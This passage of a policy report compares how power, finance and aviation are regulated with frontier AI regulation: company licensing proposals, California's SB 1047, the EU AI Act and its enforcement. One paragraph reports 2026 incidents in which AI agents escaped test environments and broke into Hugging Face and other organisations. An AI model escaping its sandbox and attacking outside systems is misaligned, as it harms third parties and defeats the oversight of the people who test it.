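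Congress made reliability standards for the power grid mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts the standards with industry specialists, and a group of voters mostly from industry votes on them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves each standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but can't write the text itself. NERC can fine companies that break an approved standard, subject to FERC's review.

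NERC has moved fastest when FERC has set a deadline. In April 2013 gunmen damaged a substation in California. In March 2014 FERC ordered NERC to propose a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. A mandatory standard for cold weather took far longer. After frozen equipment caused blackouts in Texas and nearby states in February 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended better winter preparation, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. Power plants froze again in February 2021. Millions of Texans lost power, and more than 200 people died in the storm. A mandatory standard on winter preparation took effect only in April 2023.

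The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises US brokerage firms. Most firms that deal with the public have to join, so FINRA can largely shut a firm out of the business by expelling it. FINRA writes rules of conduct, examines its members and fines offenders. Its members pay for most of this work. Its main supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), publishes FINRA's proposed rule changes for comment and normally has 45 days to decide on them, though it can extend the process to about eight months. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself, which gives it more control than FERC has over NERC.

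Two layers of supervision can still miss a fraud. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reviewed how its examiners had handled Allen Stanford, who sold fraudulent certificates of deposit through a bank in Antigua. At least five sources had given FINRA's predecessor credible warnings between 2003 and 2005, but its staff did not pursue them far enough, partly because they doubted the certificates counted as securities under US law. The SEC had also suspected Stanford for years before it sued him in 2009, when the fraud had reached about $7 billion. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if a dangerous model fell just outside its definition of a frontier model.

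### Delegated checks on the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to do all the work itself. But the manufacturers pay them and control their careers.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it act at lower speeds. Some of the FAA officials evaluating the aircraft did not learn about the change. The software relied on a single sensor, and false readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

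A House committee that investigated the crashes blamed both Boeing and the FAA in its September 2020 final report. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

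The FAA already had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault, and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries already had. The power to ground aircraft therefore did not help until officials were willing to use it on their own judgement. Congress later gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

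Aviation was one of the five programmes that passed McCray and colleagues' test, and investigators found the cause of the crashes. But a regulator that learns from accidents has to wait for them to happen, which is a poor way to learn about an AI model that could cause a catastrophe the first time it fails.

### Four tests for a proposed AI regulator

These designs and their failures suggest four questions to ask about a proposal:

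- Who may change a rule? If only the legislature can update a compute threshold, the figure will probably go out of date. If an industry body drafts the rules, the supervising agency should be able to demand a new rule and, preferably, write one itself.
- How fast can they change it? A review date means little unless somebody can enforce it, as courts did with the EPA. The regulator also needs a quicker procedure for stopping a dangerous model, because even a fast rule change takes months.
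- On what evidence? Officials need access to a developer's test results and enough expertise to dispute its conclusions. The people who assess the evidence should not answer to the company, or to the officials who will have to defend the existing rule.
- Subject to what check? Public comment, a supervising agency or a court can stop a regulator from weakening a rule to please the industry, but each also gives opponents a chance to delay a stronger one. The proposal should say which rule applies in the meantime, and what happens if nobody acts at all.

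## 2023 and 2024: companies ask for licensing, then contest California's first frontier AI bill

Within ten days in May 2023, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each set out how they wanted governments to regulate AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, two months earlier. No US law dealt specifically with such models.

### What the companies asked for in May 2023

Sam Altman was the first to ask for licensing, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, he told Senator John Kennedy that he would create a federal agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke licences if necessary. Altman also wanted safety standards, with tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the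 internet. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

Altman (2023) asked for less in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, which urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. With registration alone, officials would know that a model exists but couldn't refuse it. Altman also wanted safety requirements to adapt to new technical developments, and suggested that experts from many organisations update them regularly. He did not explain who would settle disagreements among those experts.

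Senators who supported the idea of an agency at the hearing included the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred that existing agencies regulate particular uses of AI.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published six days later, Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority for systems far more powerful than GPT-4. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and limit how widely a developer could release a system. Companies could at first adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them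 compulsory.

The three founders wanted no licences or audits for systems below that level. They thought the risks of the systems then on sale were similar to those of other internet technologies. OpenAI was therefore asking for strict rules on products it did not yet sell. Somebody who sincerely feared future systems might well ask for that, but the request also put no burden on OpenAI at the time.

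Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published the most detailed plan, *Governing AI* (2023), on 25 May. The company endorsed Altman's call for licences and supported a new regulator to issue them. A developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have inside and outside experts test it before release. Microsoft proposed starting with a compute threshold and soon replacing it with one based on capabilities, because it expected more efficient training to make any compute figure obsolete. It admitted that defining those capabilities would take more research.

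Microsoft also wanted licences for the data centres that test or run such models. Operators would have to protect the models from theft and, in sensitive cases, know who was using them. They might also have to report any customer whose computing use looked like a large training run. These reports would help officials catch unlicensed developers. Licensing would also favour Microsoft, one of the largest sellers of data centre capacity, if smaller sellers struggled to meet the conditions. Microsoft responded that developers could build their own data centres and qualify for a licence themselves.

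Google opposed creating a new regulator for AI. In *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, it recommended that existing agencies update their rules to cover AI, and that developers of high-risk systems be required to document the risks, have independent experts assess them and disclose the results. Google was more direct in its reply to a Commerce Department request for comments, which Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* quotes. There it preferred a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would advise the agencies responsible for medicine, finance and other fields. Google argued that these agencies know their industries, while a central AI agency would write rules that did not suit such varied uses.

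This approach leaves a gap for general-purpose models because Google defined a high-risk system by the use its maker intends. If Harrow, the invented developer, sold a general-purpose model to hospitals, a health regulator could check how the hospitals used it for diagnosis. But no agency would have to check whether the same model could break into hospital software, since Harrow never intended that use.

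### A licensing proposal with company co-authors

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a more detailed case for regulating frontier models. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research lab of the AI company Cohere. They stated that their employers did not necessarily agree, so the paper is evidence of what some company staff believed, not company policy.

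They argued that frontier models are unusually hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards can fail once the public is using a model, and a model can spread quickly if somebody steals or publishes it. A regulator would therefore need three building blocks:

- a process for writing safety standards and keeping them up to date;
- registration and reporting, so that officials know what developers are building;
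- a way to make developers comply, which could range from voluntary certification to fines or licences.

They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and warned that it could be too burdensome for the models of 2023. If it became necessary, they thought it might have to cover development as well as release, because someone could steal a model before its release, or a company might use one internally without ever selling it. They pointed out that experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and that laboratories holding dangerous pathogens must register with the US government and accept inspections.

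### Objections to licensing

Critics warned that a licence would protect the companies that already had one. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the government could subsidise smaller developers' compliance costs. A subsidy would pay for Harrow's tests, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for approval, and a licensed competitor could sign up Harrow's customers in the meantime. OpenAI and Microsoft answered that only a few very capable models would need licences, so a small developer would be exempt until it built one.

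Licensing posed a greater risk to developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft proposed that licensed models should run only in licensed data centres. Developers who publish weights can't control where other people run them, so this rule would in practice have banned open release above the threshold. Some supporters of licensing would welcome such a ban, since nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI promised that its proposed rules would exempt open-source projects below its threshold, but more projects would cross that threshold as open models improved.

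The regulator would also need to know which models to refuse. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities existed, and that an agency without enough experts would be easier for the industry to capture. They recommended that governments invest early in standards and testing, and wait to introduce licensing until the evidence justified it. Other researchers soon studied whether licensing was feasible. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists three works on the question, including one by Daniel Carpenter, who also helped devise the strict test for regulatory capture.

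Another objection was that licensing would delay products. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that it would treat AI products as "guilty until proven innocent" and keep useful ones from the public, Reason reported. This is a serious objection to licensing every AI tool. It is weaker against a plan to license a handful of models a year, although delaying even one of those may affect hundreds of millions of people.

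### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

In June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that OpenAI had asked European officials to narrow the EU's draft AI Act, citing documents that TIME had obtained through freedom of information requests. In a seven-page paper from September 2022, OpenAI objected to language that might classify all its general-purpose systems as "high risk" and so subject them to strict legal duties. It described its own safety measures and suggested that they were sufficient.

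The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out an amendment OpenAI had opposed and put lighter duties on general-purpose models. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that the company "got what they asked for". Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's lobbying caused them. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the Act's goals.

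The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony and could consistently want licences for future systems and light rules for GPT-3. It also asked that developers be allowed to make urgent safety updates without waiting for officials to reassess the system, which would have made the Act more adaptable. But in May 2023, the month he testified, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He later withdrew the remark. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to let legislators make them a legal minimum.

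### Voluntary promises take the place of a licence

Congress did not create a licensing agency, but on 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside their companies test new models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to publish reports on what their models could do. Many of the promises applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

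In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the public conduct of all 16 companies against these commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would also have scored badly. An official with the power to demand information could have distinguished such a company from one with poor security.

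In September 2023 Anthropic published the first company safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into levels of danger, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use, and set stronger safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

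Under such a framework, the company, rather than a licensing agency, chooses the tests, runs them and decides whether to release the model. This is quick, but it creates the same conflict of interest as letting Boeing employees check Boeing aircraft for the FAA.

The timing fits the theory that companies offer voluntary measures to forestall a law. But the government asked for the White House commitments and did not treat them as enough. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

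### SB 1047 before the August amendments

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a California bill, SB 1047, that would have turned many of these promises into legal duties. It covered models above the president's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and models of similar ability. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the weights and be able to shut the model down. They could have avoided most of these duties if they determined before training that the model would not have hazardous capabilities. The bill was meant to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on the power grid.

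It also created the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. Developers would certify their compliance to the Division every year, under penalty of perjury. The Division would review these certificates, issue guidance and advise the state's Attorney General, who could take a developer to court. The Division could not grant or refuse licences, so it was much weaker than the agency Altman had described to the Senate.

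The state Senate passed the bill in May, and by July Wiener had changed it considerably. It now covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded the compute threshold. The shutdown requirement now applied only to copies that developers controlled, so developers of open models could comply with it. Wiener had also removed the exemption for models that developers judged safe in advance. From 2027, regulators could revise the compute threshold, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

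### What Anthropic asked for and got

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. The company argued that AI safety science was too new for officials to prescribe good precautions. It wanted each developer to write its own safety plan and to be liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. The state would mostly not intervene before a catastrophe occurred.

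Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but only up to what the company can pay. If a company worth $2 billion has a model that causes $50 billion in damage, it can lose only $2 billion, and the victims bear the rest. Such a company has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, the kind SB 1047 addressed.

Wiener announced amendments on 15 August and said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the bill the legislature passed at the end of August.

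| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted. The existing Government Operations Agency took over some of its work, under rules that a nine-member board had to approve. |
| Limit enforcement before any harm to a missing or ignored safety plan, false statements about the plan, or an imminent catastrophe | Partly accepted. The main fines applied only after harm or where there was an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still ask a court to stop other violations. |
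| After a catastrophe, consider the quality of the safety plan when judging whether the developer took reasonable care | Accepted. |
| Let a state agency raise the threshold, so that the law covers fewer models | Partly accepted. The agency would update the compute threshold every year, and could also lower it. |
| Drop the duty of data centre operators to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Rejected. |
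| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the safety plan | Rejected. Employees could also report an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. |

Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury, and made anyone who modified an existing model responsible for it only if they spent at least $10 million on the changes. Other critics had attacked the same parts of the bill, so Anthropic's letter may not have been decisive on every point. The final bill still required yearly outside audits starting in 2026, and it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

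The amendments removed the specialist regulator, but the standard developers had to meet could still rise. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare the developer's safety plan with those of other companies that had similarly powerful models. If most developers adopted a better test, Harrow would have to catch up or risk losing in court, even though no official had changed a rule. But a court can do this only when somebody brings a case, and it can't help if every company's precautions are poor.

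On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". He added that Anthropic was not certain of this and still had concerns about parts of the bill. He did not endorse the bill, although the legislature had granted much of what Anthropic had asked for.

### The companies' requests and their conduct

OpenAI publicly opposed the bill the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, and that Congress had not acted. He noted that Kwon had not criticised any particular provision.

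OpenAI's preference for federal rules predated SB 1047, since Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023. But no federal bill close to passing would have imposed similar duties, and the federal bills OpenAI endorsed that summer dealt with research, education and voluntary standards. OpenAI therefore opposed binding precautions much milder than the licences it had once requested, without supporting an equally binding alternative. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, publicly criticised Altman for calling for regulation and then opposing it. Altman's tone before Congress had also changed by May 2025, when he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

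Anthropic's position had shifted too. In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders and government security experts. A year later, the company wanted developers to design their own precautions and the state to intervene mainly after harm. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and it offered replacement text. Its letter is therefore easier to reconcile with a sincere wish for regulation than OpenAI's. But the same argument counts against Anthropic's earlier proposal, since officials who can't judge a company's precautions would struggle to set a test for release.

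In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a federal law that included an independent licensing body. Microsoft welcomed it, writing in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* that the outline reflected many of the company's own principles. Microsoft was less visible in the fight over California's SB 1047, which was opposed by TechNet, a trade association it belongs to.

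Google was more consistent than OpenAI. It had rejected a central AI regulator in 2023, and in 2024 it raised concerns about the bill in a letter to Wiener. Meta, which had not asked for licensing either, feared that developers would stop publishing models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Its largest open model, released in July 2024, used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a successor trained with about 2.6 times as much compute would have reached the bill's compute threshold. Elon Musk, who owned the frontier developer xAI, supported the bill even though it could have covered his company's models.

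### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that "adaptability is critical" in regulating such a young technology. He argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

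Newsom's criticism was right about the $100 million cost threshold. If better training methods let a developer build a dangerous model for $20 million, the agency could not have covered it, even by lowering the compute threshold. But the bill was more adaptable than he suggested, because the agency had to update the compute threshold every year. If it missed the first deadline, the original compute threshold would have stayed in force. Newsom could have asked for an adjustable cost threshold too. A law based on high-risk settings, which Google had preferred in 2023, would have missed a model that helps somebody make a weapon but is never used in a setting such as a hospital or a bank.

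Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence. He also rejected the idea that the state should wait for a catastrophe before acting. He asked a group of academics to help develop an evidence-based approach for the state, and their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025.

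## 2021 to 2026: the European Union builds a regulator that can revise its own rules

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, two months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It covers the same kind of model as the California bill and gives a specialist regulator the power to take such a model off the market.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law on particular uses of AI. Systems for tasks such as hiring would count as high-risk and have to meet strict requirements. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some after ChatGPT appeared, while OpenAI and other companies lobbied to keep them light. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted to rely on codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. In December the negotiators compromised by putting short, general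 duties in the statute and leaving the details to a code of practice. In early 2024 the Commission set up the European AI Office within its own staff to enforce these duties.

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It classes the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale, as having "systemic risk". Their developers must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

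### Which models the strictest duties cover

Under the main test, given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model belongs in the strictest group if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, a tenth of the threshold proposed in California's SB 1047. Meta trained its largest open model of July 2024 with nearly four times as much compute as the European threshold, but less than the Californian one.

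*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the strict duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. SB 1047 gave officials no such power over models that were cheap to train. The Act gives part of the job of spotting these models to a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can send the AI Office a formal alert if at least 31 of them, a simple majority, vote for it. The Commission may then investigate, but *Article 90* does not oblige it to.

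The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends specified parts of a statute without new legislation. The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend this period to six months. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but it sets no review date.

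Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 an internal Commission note prioritized reviewing the threshold that year, according to LexisNexis (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would soon cross the threshold (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The Commission's edition of the Act from 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

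Leaving the threshold unchanged keeps more models under the strict duties, but it also makes a small staff supervise models that are no longer among the most dangerous. Unlike the US air standards, the threshold has no review date that a court could enforce.

### A code of practice instead of a detailed statute

The Act requires developers to test their riskiest models but does not specify which tests are good enough. The code of practice fills in such details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

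The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting. They began in September 2024 and published three drafts. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others could comment on them. Developers of general-purpose models attended separate workshops with the experts. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave developers privileged access. The Commission said that the code was mainly addressed to developers and that all participants could read the workshop minutes. The minutes would show other participants what the companies had asked for, but would not give campaign groups the same chance to argue with the drafters in person.

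The changes between drafts only partly support the complaint. The drafters at first listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. By the third draft, developers only had to consider whether it was relevant. The final code requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

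The drafts became more definite about outside evaluation. The first called for "sufficient" independent testing before release and left most of the details open. The third required an outside assessment, with exceptions. Under the final code, a developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call lasting 20 business days is one acceptable way to search. These exceptions are reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but the developer is the first to judge whether they apply.

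*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Google signed but warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, because it considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal mainly means it must defend its own methods to the AI Office.

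The AI Office can encourage revisions to the code without new legislation from the Parliament. Officials can also clarify a vague commitment without revising it. In October 2026 the Commission published a report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, with a checklist for deciding who inside a company oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks its systemic risks. A developer could adopt the checklist at once, but officials would find it harder to punish a company for ignoring advice than for breaking a rule.

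### What the AI Office can do to a developer

Developers of new models have had to comply with the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. In May 2026 it met Anthropic several times about Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, but did not get access to it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI, which had offered access to one of its own models.

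Suppose Harrow now sells its model in Europe. The Commission can request the results of Harrow's hacking tests, and *Article 91* requires Harrow to supply them. If the results aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and Harrow must give the evaluators access. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require Harrow to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or require Harrow to withdraw or recall it.

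A developer that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Harrow, with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum would be $60 million, a third of the amount needed to deter the early launch in the first Harrow example. The power to restrict sales is the stronger threat, because losing European customers could cost far more.

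The AI Office therefore has blocking power without being a licensing agency. Harrow could challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in the Act's procedures, that label means a company need not reply, but for general-purpose models Article 91 makes a reply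 compulsory.

Two incidents that summer had made the questions about safety more urgent. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public found out, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

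On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. It asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said officials had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that they had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a duty to report incidents can't give officials the full picture, however honest the companies are. The AI Office also took more than three months after Anthropic's disclosure to ask these questions.

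Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers an unreleased model that escapes from a test, even if the model attacks a hospital. The code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's development, but a company that hasn't signed could reject that reading of the Act.

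By early December 2026, the only publicly known enforcement was requests for information. Virkkunen said that requests always come first and that investigations could follow. Several campaign groups and researchers had already urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. Their open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about their computing use and test results. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will never use its stronger powers.

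The AI Office may hesitate for political reasons, however, because it belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. A Commission worried about tariffs might be as reluctant to block an American model as the FAA was to ground the 737 MAX. An agency independent of the Commission would be less exposed to this pressure.

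### Staff and outside experts

In late July 2026, the unit that supervises the most capable models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The whole AI Office had about 145. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a researcher's estimate that supervising these models would probably take more than 150 people, and attributes slow recruitment to the EU's fixed pay scales. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. The unit may have been about to double, but 38 is so close to 36 that AP may have been describing the existing staff.

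The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. During that time the experts wrote the code and companies decided whether to sign it. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

The Scientific Panel makes up for some of this. Its members include Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 paper on regulating frontier models, and it contributed questions to the requests about the summer's incidents. But national governments had restricted the choice of members by obtaining a seat for each EU country and reserving 80 percent of the seats for the EU and four neighbouring countries. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, feared this would keep out people with experience of testing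 frontier models.

The panel also partly separates assessing evidence from deciding on rules, a separation that McCray and colleagues found in successful US programmes. But the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the AI Office had appointed the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate as its Lead Scientific Adviser, and the Commission's list of panel members from November 2026 also includes him. One member out of 60 holding both roles can't control the panel's votes, but more such appointments would make its alerts less independent.

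### How the EU changed the law to delay it

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus became law in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

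There was a practical case for the delay, because companies would otherwise have had to comply with rules whose details nobody had settled. The technical standards for high-risk systems were unfinished, and the Commission had missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, as Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026) noted. But the delay also means that job applicants rejected by a faulty system have to wait longer for the Act's protection. It also sets an awkward precedent, because members of the largely industry-staffed standards committee now know that unfinished work can postpone their employers' duties.

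The same package made other parts of the law stricter. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. It also gave the AI Office more responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Amending the statute took about eight months. The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new statute, but the threshold was under discussion by July 2025 and was still unchanged a year later. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, so legislators who wanted to postpone them had to finish before then. The Commission had no comparable deadline for deciding on the threshold.

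## January 2025 to May 2026: companies seek one federal rule and back state transparency laws

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order in January 2025, while the EU's experts were drafting their code of practice. This ended the main federal rule for frontier models, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a new AI Action Plan should contain. The companies had until mid-March to reply, and the administration had already promised to remove burdens on them.

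### What the companies asked the White House for

OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wanted the Department of Commerce to run it, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models. Participating companies would keep officials informed about what their models could do. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. He cited California's vetoed SB 1047 as an example. He conceded in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

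He argued that state legislators could enforce their rules more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones, so the rules might slow down only the American developers. He also counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. The bill count is the weaker argument, because most state bills never become law and many of these have nothing to do with frontier models.

Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that OpenAI had loudly called for legislation a year or two earlier, and that most leading developers had already promised the Biden administration the kind of testing OpenAI was now offering. OpenAI was therefore asking for a ban on state rules in return for something it already did, as a company would if it wanted to prevent a stronger law. Under OpenAI's plan, Harrow could have shown Commerce its hospital test results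 and launched the model anyway, and no state could have required it to do more.

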